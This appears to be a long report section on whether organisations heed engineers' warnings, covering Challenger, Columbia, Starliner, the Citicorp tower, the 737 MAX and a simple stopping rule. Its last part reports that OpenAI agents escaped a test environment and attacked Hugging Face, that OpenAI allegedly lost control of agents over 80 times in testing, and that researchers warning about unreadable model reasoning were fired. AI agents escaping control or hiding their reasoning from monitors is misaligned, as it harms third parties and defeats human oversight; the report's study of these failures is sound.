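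Robison and colleagues' reply does not show that the engineers' case was strong. They admit that two flights are little evidence for a general conclusion, and that the presentation could have been better. The engineers' own charts also listed four test motors that had fired with rings at 47°F to 50°F without leaking, which weakened the case for 53°F as a limit. The engineers gave more weight to flights than to tests, and they believed that no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed. Because they had lost that argument in August 1985, they fell back on a narrower rule, that NASA should not launch in conditions colder than any it had experience of.

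Tufte was right that somebody should have compared all the flights. But NASA and Thiokol had a year to do it after the cold flight of January 1985, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident faulted both for never doing so. The engineers who had only a few hours before the teleconference were the least able to do it.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Before anyone mentioned the cold, the managers and engineers also disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman recorded estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ran from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

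The shuttle's record up to January 1986 could not settle the disagreement. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights was still 79%, so managers who took those flights as proof of safety would probably have seen the same record even at that risk. Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one turn concludes that the next is less risky. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

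NASA had little interest in calculating such odds. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". After the accident, a National Academies committee did a trend and risk analysis of the old O-ring data, partly to show NASA how to do one.

### A rule for stopping

Let p be the probability of disaster if the project goes ahead, L the harm a disaster would cause, and C the harm a delay would cause. Going ahead causes p × L of harm on average, while waiting causes C for certain, so waiting is better when p is greater than C / L. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a delay, waiting is better when the probability of disaster is above 1%.

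Suppose 2% of launches would end in disaster, and engineers warn before 80% of the bad launches and 10% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. In 1,000 launches, 20 are bad and 980 are good. The engineers warn before 16 of the bad ones and 98 of the good ones, or 114 in all. A launch with a warning has about a 14% chance of disaster (16 in 114). That is far above the 1% threshold, so the launch should stop, even though 86% of the warnings are false alarms.

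| Policy over 1,000 launches | Delays | Disasters | Total cost, counting a delay as 1 and a disaster as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Delay after every warning | 114 | 4 | 514 |
| Delay every launch | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A manager who heeds every warning will delay a project unnecessarily about six times for each disaster she prevents, but she will still do far better than one who heeds none. Heeding every warning is worthwhile unless a disaster is less than about seven times as bad as a delay.

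In this example the risk before anyone speaks is 2%, which is above the threshold, so a manager who knew nothing else should delay every launch. She can go ahead when her engineers raise no warning, because only four of the 886 launches without a warning are bad, or about 0.5%. If engineers who fear for their standing warn before only 40% of the bad launches, 12 of the 894 unwarned launches are bad. That is 1.3%, which is above the threshold, so the absence of a warning no longer justifies launching. An organisation that discourages warnings therefore can't rely on their absence when it decides whether to launch.

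A warning's strength can be measured by how many times more often it comes before a bad launch than before a good one. In the example, warnings come before 80% of bad launches and 10% of good ones, a ratio of eight. A warning multiplies the odds of disaster by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49. Engineers who object before every launch have a ratio of one, so their objections should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

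The same warning can look decisive to an engineer and negligible to a manager because they start from different estimates of the risk. In Feynman's figures, the engineers started at 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. A warning with a ratio of eight raises the engineers' estimate to about 7.5%, but management's only to 8 in 100,000. Raising management's estimate to a 1% threshold would take a warning with a ratio of about 1,000. Hardly any engineer's judgement is that reliable, so managers who believed the 1 in 100,000 figure would have had little reason to listen to anyone.

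The simple rule assumes that waiting removes the danger. If waiting only lowers the risk from p to a smaller value q, it is worthwhile when p − q is greater than C / L. On the 1989 estimates, warming the joints from 31°F to 60°F would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. NASA should therefore have waited unless the delay was more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its seven crew, and a delay of a few days was far less bad than that. George Hardy of Marshall held a stricter standard. Robison and colleagues quote him as hoping it was obvious that no sane person would willingly make a flight riskier to save a little time. He launched because he did not believe the risk had increased.

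Columbia's managers fit the modified rule in a different way. Photographs of the wing would have taken very little effort to get, so even a small chance of serious damage should have justified them. But Linda Ham thought that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. If that were true, q would equal p and the photographs would be worthless. Her conclusion followed from her belief, but she made the mistake of not checking whether the belief was true.

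The philosopher Huw Price defends a broader version of this reasoning in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from Heather Douglas, another philosopher. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful, whereas a criminal court accepts some wrong acquittals because wrong convictions are considered worse. In each, the worse error determines who carries the burden of proof.

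Price considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a dreadful enough prediction could be grounds for stopping any project. He sees this objection in Lawrence Mulloy's question about waiting until April. He replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the objection fails when the probabilities are not tiny. His main example is the claim that advanced AI could threaten human survival, a risk that he notes some leading scientists put far above negligible.

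The reply is incomplete because Price's principle concerns whether to take a risk seriously, which is a smaller step than stopping a project. An organisation can investigate a warning with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right without halting the project. A decision to stop must also account for the harm from delay, which a principle that weighs only the disaster leaves out. Organisations can set that balance in advance. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper for the National Academy of Engineering by an analyst who studied the shuttle's tiles after Challenger, offers a formal method for choosing the level at which a monitoring system should raise an alarm.

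### Warnings overruled without disaster

The rule implies that managers will sometimes be right to go ahead despite a warning, and that many who are wrong to do so will still avoid disaster. NASA has provided two well-known examples since the loss of Columbia.

At NASA's June 2006 readiness review for STS-121, a flight of the shuttle Discovery, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Christopher Scolese recommended against launching. O'Connor had questioned the reasoning about foam in 2002. Foam had come off the tank again on the previous flight, in 2005, and NASA had since removed the large ramp it came from. O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to redesign some smaller foam ramps as well, because those could also break off and hit the orbiter.

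Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their case and decided to launch. He reasoned that if foam damaged Discovery, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle collected them, so he was risking a vehicle but probably not seven lives. He also argued that a long delay would create more schedule pressure later by crowding the remaining station flights together before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese accepted that the crew could get home and did not appeal. Discovery lifted off on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later.

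In terms of the stopping rule, Griffin had reduced L and argued that C was higher than it seemed. The safe landing did not prove him right, since O'Connor and Scolese had also expected the crew to return safely. They had objected to a risk that would probably not materialise on any single flight, and NASA later redesigned the ramps. But the episode differs from Challenger and Columbia because people with the standing to object warned the person who could stop the launch, and he gave reasons that addressed their warning.

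The other case is Orion, the capsule NASA built to take astronauts to the Moon. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, which is designed to char and wear away gradually on re-entry. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in late 2022, charred material instead broke off in more than 100 places, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. Losing that material could expose the capsule to temperatures of up to 5,000°F (2,760°C), and the fragments could damage its parachutes. In May 2024, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* reported that engineers were considering changes to either the shield or the capsule's route through the atmosphere.

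According to NASA, engineers compared about 200 samples from the shield with readings from sensors inside it and concluded that gas had built up pressure in the less permeable parts of the Avcoat until it cracked. The more permeable parts had not lost material in the same way, which supports this conclusion. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that a large part of the cause was Orion's "skip entry", in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere and rises again before its final descent.

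NASA kept the existing heat shield on Artemis II and changed the route. Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026) reports that the new path shortened the distance flown during re-entry from 2,300 nautical miles to about 1,700 (from 4,260 km to 3,150 km). The best-known critic of this decision, Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA, argued that the agency did not understand the cracking well enough to put people behind the same shield.

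Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon and splashed down on 10 April 2026. Its commander, Reid Wiseman, saw "a little bit of char loss" on the shoulder of the shield, where it meets the cone of the capsule, as quoted in *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. A preliminary inspection found minimal char loss and no cracked tiles, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that images would show a "stark difference" from Artemis I, WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* reports. These were first looks at the surface. NASA planned to extract samples and X-ray the inside of the shield over the summer, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?*

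The state of the shield is better evidence than the crew's survival. Even if the chance of disaster had been one in 20, the crew would have come home 19 times out of 20, so their return is weak evidence that the critics overestimated the danger. But a shield that was still cracking for reasons NASA had misunderstood would probably have lost more than a little char. The small loss therefore supports NASA's explanation of the cause and its decision to change the route.

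The outcome of Artemis II does not show that the original concern was a false alarm. NASA changed the route because of the damage to Artemis I, so Artemis II did not repeat the conditions that caused it. The critics lost the argument over the shield, but Artemis II is an awkward example for either side because it could be counted as a warning that was overruled without harm or as a warning that worked.

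### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had heard about, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

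The software designer Bruce Tognazzini argues that Tufte's graph "would have eliminated all doubt" in the managers' minds and saved the crew. But on the 1989 estimate, even a complete analysis of the flights would have put Challenger's chance of surviving a launch at 31°F as high as 87%. A manager could have looked at the graph and correctly concluded that the shuttle would probably survive. The graph should have stopped the launch anyway, because a 13% risk was intolerable. The engineers' advice would have been just as good if Challenger had come back, though few people outside Thiokol would have heard of it.

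Robison and colleagues propose judging people only on what they knew or should have known. They compare Tufte's criticism to blaming Caesar for not foreseeing Brutus. They use the principle to clear the engineers, but it also protects managers. Under it, Mulloy is responsible for what he heard on the call and for the launch constraint he had waived on six flights in a row, but not for the full graph of 23 flights, which nobody had shown him.

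Choosing cases by their outcome distorts the picture further. Writers study warnings that came before disasters because investigators publish them, while a warning before an uneventful flight usually goes unpublished. Price illustrates his principle with the *Titanic* and Challenger. Three of this report's four main cases also became famous through fatal accidents, and the fourth, the atomic bomb, became famous because governments used it. In cases chosen this way, the builders are nearly always right, and they would be even if most warnings were mistaken.

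In a memo of 31 July 1985, Boisjoly warned that the shuttle's booster seals could cost lives. NASA then launched five shuttles that returned safely before it launched Challenger. The day before Challenger's launch, a reviewer could have called the memo a false alarm, though nobody does today. Both judgments leave out that a risk of a few per cent per flight would usually produce a run of successes like this before a disaster.

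No accident has yet confirmed the FAA specialists' warning about the 737 MAX's rudder cable, just as none had confirmed Boisjoly's memo before Challenger. The specialists may have exaggerated the danger, or the event they warned about may be rare and not have happened yet.

### What a fair sample would need

To find out how well a builder's warning predicts failure, a researcher would need to know how often builders also warn about projects that turn out well. The researcher would have to start with a complete list of decisions, such as every shuttle readiness review, and record who objected to what before looking up what happened. Somebody who did not know the outcomes would then have to grade how specific and how serious each objection was. Otherwise a vague complaint that preceded a crash will look like a clear warning.

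The sample would also have to be large. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, and even if its engineers are counted as having warned before both losses, two cases are too few to show how reliable their warnings were. Engineers who warn before 80% of disasters would warn before both 64% of the time, but engineers who warn before only 40% would still do so 16% of the time. Because disasters are rare, researchers would have to study the damage that precedes them. Damage is a far more useful outcome to predict because it is more common, occurring in the field joints on seven of the 23 flights in Simonoff's table. Researchers could also credit an engineer whose fears were justified on a flight that landed safely.

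The hardest warnings to evaluate are the ones managers heeded. When NASA postpones a launch, nobody finds out whether the shuttle would have been lost, so the record doesn't show whether the delay was necessary. Sometimes engineers can test the hardware afterwards, for instance by chilling a joint to the temperature they feared. Without such a test, researchers can count the false alarms among the warnings that managers overruled, but not among those they heeded.

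## When have warnings stopped a project, and which reforms helped?

One warning that managers heeded was partly tested afterwards. In 2024 NASA refused to bring two astronauts home in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry crews to the International Space Station, and flew it back empty.

### Starliner's empty return

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 for a test flight of about eight days. As they approached the station, five of the thrusters that steer Starliner failed and it could no longer move forward, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Four of the thrusters came back after test firings, and the crew docked. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that if no thrusters had recovered, the astronauts could not have controlled either a docking or a return to Earth (Clark 2025, *Safety panel says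 NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*).

Ground tests showed that heat made a Teflon part inside the thrusters swell and block the propellant. Engineers still could not work out how much firing a thruster could take before it weakened. The capsule needed those thrusters to hold it steady while larger engines slowed it for re-entry. "We just don't know how much we can use the thrusters," said Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, quoted in The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*

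Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) says that by August, Boeing's managers were convinced that engineers understood the fault and that the crew could fly home in Starliner. When NASA polled the senior managers of its human spaceflight organisations on 24 August, all of them wanted the crew on a different vehicle, Bowersox said, as collectSPACE (2024) reported. Wilmore and Williams spent 286 days in orbit and came back in a Dragon capsule made by SpaceX, Boeing's competitor.

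Starliner landed safely in September, but one thruster on the section that would have carried the crew failed on the way down. Investigators later found that this left a single working thruster for one direction of control, and that losing it too would have killed a crew. Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, but with no backup left. The failed thruster was a different type from the ones NASA had spent the summer testing, so the doubters were right about the capsule but had not identified the part that failed. The safety panel could not establish how NASA came to waive its rule on backups for these thrusters, apparently without the data to justify it.

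### Two verdicts on one summer

The panel praised the decision in its annual report (NASA, 2025), writing that the agency "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe", and that the technical experts had an appropriate voice. By this account, NASA had finally reversed the mistake it made with Challenger and Columbia, when engineers had to prove that there was danger.

NASA's own investigators were much harsher. They interviewed 66 people for a report released in February 2026. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe. One said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Another called the meetings the ugliest environment they had worked in. Steve Stich, manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversaw Starliner, had told reporters in September 2024 that he would not call the discussions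 heated.

The two verdicts probably describe different parts of the same process. Panel members had watched formal meetings, including readiness reviews, while the investigators also heard about the weeks of argument in between. The panel became more critical. In December 2025 Precourt said that many staff thought their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home in Starliner. He would have preferred a rule that excluded Starliner until engineers could ensure the failures would not recur.

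Pressure from outside the programme seems to have changed the rule in practice. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the station programme, the flight operations staff and NASA's technical authorities all felt ignored, and that it took a "governance intervention" to make sure engineers did more analysis before the final decision. Some interviewees traced the programme's attitude to managers' experience on the shuttle, where a damaged vehicle was normally the only way home. Starliner's crew could return on Dragon instead, and NASA had already met the test objectives that required people aboard.

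Earlier warnings about the thrusters had not stopped the crewed flight. Some thrusters had malfunctioned on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heating problem. That looks like normalisation of deviance. The investigators also found strong schedule pressure. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch.

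NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself over Boeing's Starliner test flight (Wattles 2026, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, called this arrangement inconsistent with NASA's safety culture. In February 2026 he classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, which also covers Challenger and Columbia, though damage of more than $2 million is enough to qualify. A week later NASA announced replacements for Bowersox, who was retiring, and Stich (Tribou, *NASA announces leadership shakeup in wake of Boeing Starliner criticism*). *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (Fortune 2026) reports that NASA now plans a cargo-only flight by December 2026 and no crew until 2028.

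### LeMessurier and the Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier, a structural engineer, warned about a building he had designed, the 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan, which opened in 1977. It stands on columns nine storeys high, placed at the middle of each side instead of at the corners because a church occupies one corner of the site. Diagonal steel braces carry the wind's force down to the columns.

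By LeMessurier's account, a student's question in 1978 led him to recheck the tower for winds blowing against its corners. He calculated that these winds raised the force in some braces by 40%. He had also learned that the steel contractor had bolted the brace joints instead of welding them as he intended, and that his own firm had approved the change.

The 40% increase in the wind's pull became a 160% increase in the load on the bolts. The building's weight squeezed the braces together and cancelled part of the pull, so the bolts had to hold only the remainder. The two percentages imply that the weight cancelled about 75 of every 100 units of the original pull, leaving 25 for the bolts. When the pull rose to 140, the weight still cancelled 75, and the bolts had to carry 65.

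Wind-tunnel specialists in Canada helped LeMessurier estimate the danger. The tower relied on a powered damper to reduce its swaying, and if the electricity failed, a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint could be expected about once in 16 years. LeMessurier told the architect, the insurers and then the leaders of Citicorp, who agreed to repairs. For about two months, welders worked at night to fix steel plates over the joints, while the city and the Red Cross prepared an evacuation plan. A hurricane approached in September but turned out to sea.

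The public heard about it only in 1995, when the journalist Joe Morgenstern told the story in *The New Yorker*. His account made LeMessurier a standard example in engineering ethics courses, but it relied heavily on what LeMessurier remembered and wished to say. Diane Hartley, who wrote her undergraduate thesis at Princeton on the tower, later recognised herself as a likely source of the question. She recalled that an engineer at LeMessurier's firm had reassured her about the design. If she was the student, the first response to the warning was much like the replies Boeing's engineers received.

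Eugene Kremer, an architecture professor, objected to the secrecy. Citicorp and the engineers gave the press a reassuring explanation for the welding, the neighbours could not judge the risk for themselves, and other designers learned nothing from the mistake for 17 years.

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, have since modelled the wind on a tower of this shape with modern methods. They found that winds against the corners were not the worst case, so the repairs may not have been necessary. Even so, Citicorp was right to make them. The chance that the occupied skyscraper would collapse appeared to be several per cent a year, and Citicorp could remove the danger for a few million dollars without closing the building.

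### The safety office that did not stop Columbia

NASA has repeatedly tried institutional remedies. After Challenger, the presidential commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the teleconference the night before the launch. It recommended a safety office independent of the programmes it checked, whose head would report directly to the administrator, and NASA set one up in 1986. NASA also redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and no booster joint failed on the 110 launches that followed.

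The new safety office did less well. Its head in 2003, Bryan O'Connor, heard about the request for pictures of Columbia's wing and deferred to the shuttle's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office could set policy and give advice but did not control the safety staff at NASA's field centres, who depended on the programmes they were checking for data and much of their funding. The office therefore let people raise warnings outside the project, but its head had no power to halt it.

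Columbia is only one test of the office, and nobody has counted the flaws the office may have caught in 17 years, but the office existed to handle exactly this kind of case.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

After Columbia, the Board recommended separating the power to waive a technical requirement from the people responsible for schedule and cost. NASA gave that power to technical authorities, who are senior specialists in engineering, safety and health whose funding does not come from the programme. A programme manager who wants to depart from one of their requirements needs their agreement. If they cannot agree, either side can appeal to higher management, up to the NASA administrator. Anyone else who objects to a decision can ask higher management to formally review the objection.

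This arrangement brought the objections of O'Connor and the chief engineer to the administrator before Discovery's launch in 2006, although he overruled them.

Starliner was a harder test. The technical authorities helped secure the right outcome, although the investigators found that they felt undervalued. The formal dissent process was of little use in midsummer, because it let people object to decisions but not to a preference that managers had not yet declared. When reporters asked about rumours of dissent that August, NASA officials said the agency had not yet decided, so there was nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said that most people simply wanted more data. But staff already believed that the programme had made up its mind.

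The panel thought NASA could have avoided much of this by declaring a mishap soon after the docking, which would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. Without the declaration, Precourt said, it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could decide.

Technical authority also requires technical knowledge. NASA bought Starliner flights as a service and left most of the design to Boeing. According to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, Isaacman said the agency therefore lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence. The problem may be growing. NASA says the safety panel's 2025 annual report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, and SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will shrink the agency's staff to its smallest size since 1960.

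### The 2020 law and Boeing

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, in response to the two 737 MAX crashes. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot, which would have covered MCAS. The FAA approves the individual Boeing employees who act on its behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined. The law also protects employees of manufacturers and their suppliers from retaliation for reporting safety problems.

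It also required an outside panel of experts to examine Boeing. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised the unit that works for the FAA so that fewer managers could interfere with its members, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Some employees doubted that the company's reporting system would protect them.

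A month before that report, the panel had come off the Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Four bolts were missing. Workers at the Renton factory had opened the panel to repair rivets and left no record of the job, and the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee them. The accident is an imperfect test of the 2020 law, which mostly concerns how the FAA approves designs, but it suggests that Boeing had not absorbed warnings like the one Ed Pierson gave about the same factory in 2018.

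Congress also weakened one of its own requirements under schedule pressure. The law barred the FAA, after 27 December 2022, from certifying an airliner without a modern system for sorting cockpit alarms. Boeing had not finished certifying two new versions of the MAX by then, and redesigning their cockpits would have been expensive. Congress lifted the deadline that month and, in exchange, required Boeing to add another check on the angle-of-attack readings across the whole MAX fleet.

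The law has probably reduced the chance of another MCAS, because concealing such a system is now clearly illegal and Boeing's representatives can speak to the FAA more freely. Boeing has not launched an all-new airliner since the law passed, so the law has not yet been tested on a large new design.

### What happened to those who warned

After Roger Boisjoly testified about Challenger, he was isolated at Thiokol, went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress and never returned to his job. A court dismissed his lawsuits against the company. He spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

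Thiokol also reassigned Allan McDonald after his testimony, but the commission's chairman, William Rogers, publicly rebuked the company, and a congressman introduced a resolution to bar it from future NASA contracts unless it restored McDonald to his position. Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the joint, and he retired as a vice president in 2001. Both men had warned about the same launch and testified to the same commission. McDonald seems to have fared better because powerful people were willing to threaten Thiokol on his behalf, and a system of protection should not depend on that.

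Aviation whistleblowers have had legal protection since 2000, but John Barnett's case shows how slowly it can work. Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, reported that there were sharp metal shavings near flight-control wiring and that defective parts had gone missing. The FAA confirmed some of his concerns. He left Boeing in 2017 and filed a complaint with the Labor Department, alleging that managers had retaliated against him. The case was still unresolved in March 2024, when he died while in Charleston to give evidence. The police concluded that his death was a suicide. His family sued Boeing, which settled the following year.

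Others have had mixed experiences under the 2020 law. Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, the company that made MAX fuselages, said he had reported wrongly drilled holes in a part that holds cabin pressure. Spirit fired him in April 2023. That August, Boeing and Spirit acknowledged a problem with such holes. Dean complained to the Labor Department that Spirit had retaliated against him. He died of an infection in 2024. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had excluded and threatened him for questioning how the company joined sections of the 787. Boeing disputed his technical claims and said its tests had found no sign of fatigue.

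These cases became known because something went wrong for the person involved, so they cannot show how often companies punish engineers who speak up. They do show that the law offers compensation after the harm, often years later, but does not make anyone act on the original warning. A legal remedy also would not have addressed Rodney Rocha's reluctance to bypass the chain of command over Columbia.

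### What the successful warnings had in common

| Case | Did someone who could stop the project hear the warning? | Could anyone get more evidence? | Did a channel exist outside the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | No | Not in one evening | Yes, but nobody used it |
| Columbia | Ham heard of the request, but not who made it | Yes, and she stopped it | Yes, but safety officials deferred |
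| 737 MAX | Teal did not learn that MCAS used one sensor | Yes, in a simulator | Yes, the FAA, but nobody is known to have used it for MCAS |
| Atomic bomb | Yes, in part | No test could settle the question | Yes, through Bard |
| Starliner | Yes | Yes, through weeks of tests | Yes, through several NASA organisations |
| Citicorp | Yes | Yes, from a wind tunnel | Yes, through insurers, outside engineers and the city |

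The authority to stop a project matters most, but the atomic bomb shows that whoever holds it must be open to changing course as well as hear the warning. Evidence helped make decision-makers open to this at NASA in 2024 and at Citicorp. Bowersox could cite tests that had failed to explain the thruster problems, and LeMessurier could give the bank a figure for the chance that its tower would collapse. People outside each project could check these claims, so the outcome did not depend on how much managers trusted the engineer who raised them.

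A simpler explanation is that these warnings were easier to heed. NASA could bring Starliner's crew home on Dragon, and Citicorp could repair its tower while tenants went on using it, so neither had to give up the project. Boeing would have owed Southwest hundreds of millions of dollars if it had heeded its warnings, and the officials of 1945 expected that heeding theirs would mean a longer war. This explains a good deal, but not Columbia, where photographs would have cost far less than the rescue of Starliner's crew. The difference was that Ham could end the search for evidence by herself, whereas no single manager could in 2024, because several organisations had a say and some did not report to the programme.

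Protection from reprisal has the weakest support in these cases. LeMessurier had it in effect, since his insurers paid part of the repair bill and his reputation grew. Starliner's critics did not feel protected, but their view prevailed anyway. Many engineers and several organisations were involved, so the decision could have been the same even if some of them had stayed silent. When a lone engineer raises a concern, like the one at Boeing who asked about a single sensor, fear of reprisal can be enough to end the warning. Protection is therefore likely to matter most where few people know of the danger.

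## Have AI companies overruled warnings from their own staff?

OpenAI has overruled staff warnings at least once, judging by emails that reporters have seen. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reports that two employees wrote to top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

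Months later, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That is what one would expect if the employees were right about the monitoring.

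The evidence that this exchange took place is good because the reporters saw the messages. The evidence that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to talk. The article does not name the executives who replied or give the exact timing of their replies. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed to its readers. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the paper that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some of its AI development. In the remarks the paper printed, he did not dispute the emails.

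Like Thiokol's engineers, the two employees reached people who could act, and those people put the schedule first. The employees warned executives that the company could not see well enough what its models were doing, but as far as the report shows, they did not predict a particular failure. In that respect, their warning was closer to the request for photographs of Columbia's wing. OpenAI later produced some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October OpenAI said it had replayed the July events through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran that replay itself and already knew what the attack looked like, so monitors installed in the spring might have done worse.

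The emails were apparently not an isolated case. Two employees told The New York Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that OpenAI dismissed them or acted too slowly. Outside security researchers described similar treatment. When the firm Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, called its efforts "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. Patrick Wardle, of the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, found a flaw that exposed users' chat logs. His report sat in the official queue until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

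California's complaint goes further, alleging that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The wording leaves open whether OpenAI overruled a warning by ignoring the signs or missed them through the poor monitoring that its employees had described. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

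Twenty House Democrats also asked about the emails in a 29 October letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They noted that the company had answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August without mentioning that its staff had warned executives, Constantin reports.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. They had been giving a different warning, about how people check what an AI system is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought", as developers call it, for signs of misbehaviour. A new design could make a model more capable by letting it reason more internally, where nobody can read it.

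The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how the warning spread. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject.

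On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything to The Information.

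OpenAI has publicly explained the firings only in general terms. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct that broke its rules on handling information. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company adds that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. The company wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers say they received no written reasons, and each describes being told a different reason.

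| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack | Talking to METR was his job, because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
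| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

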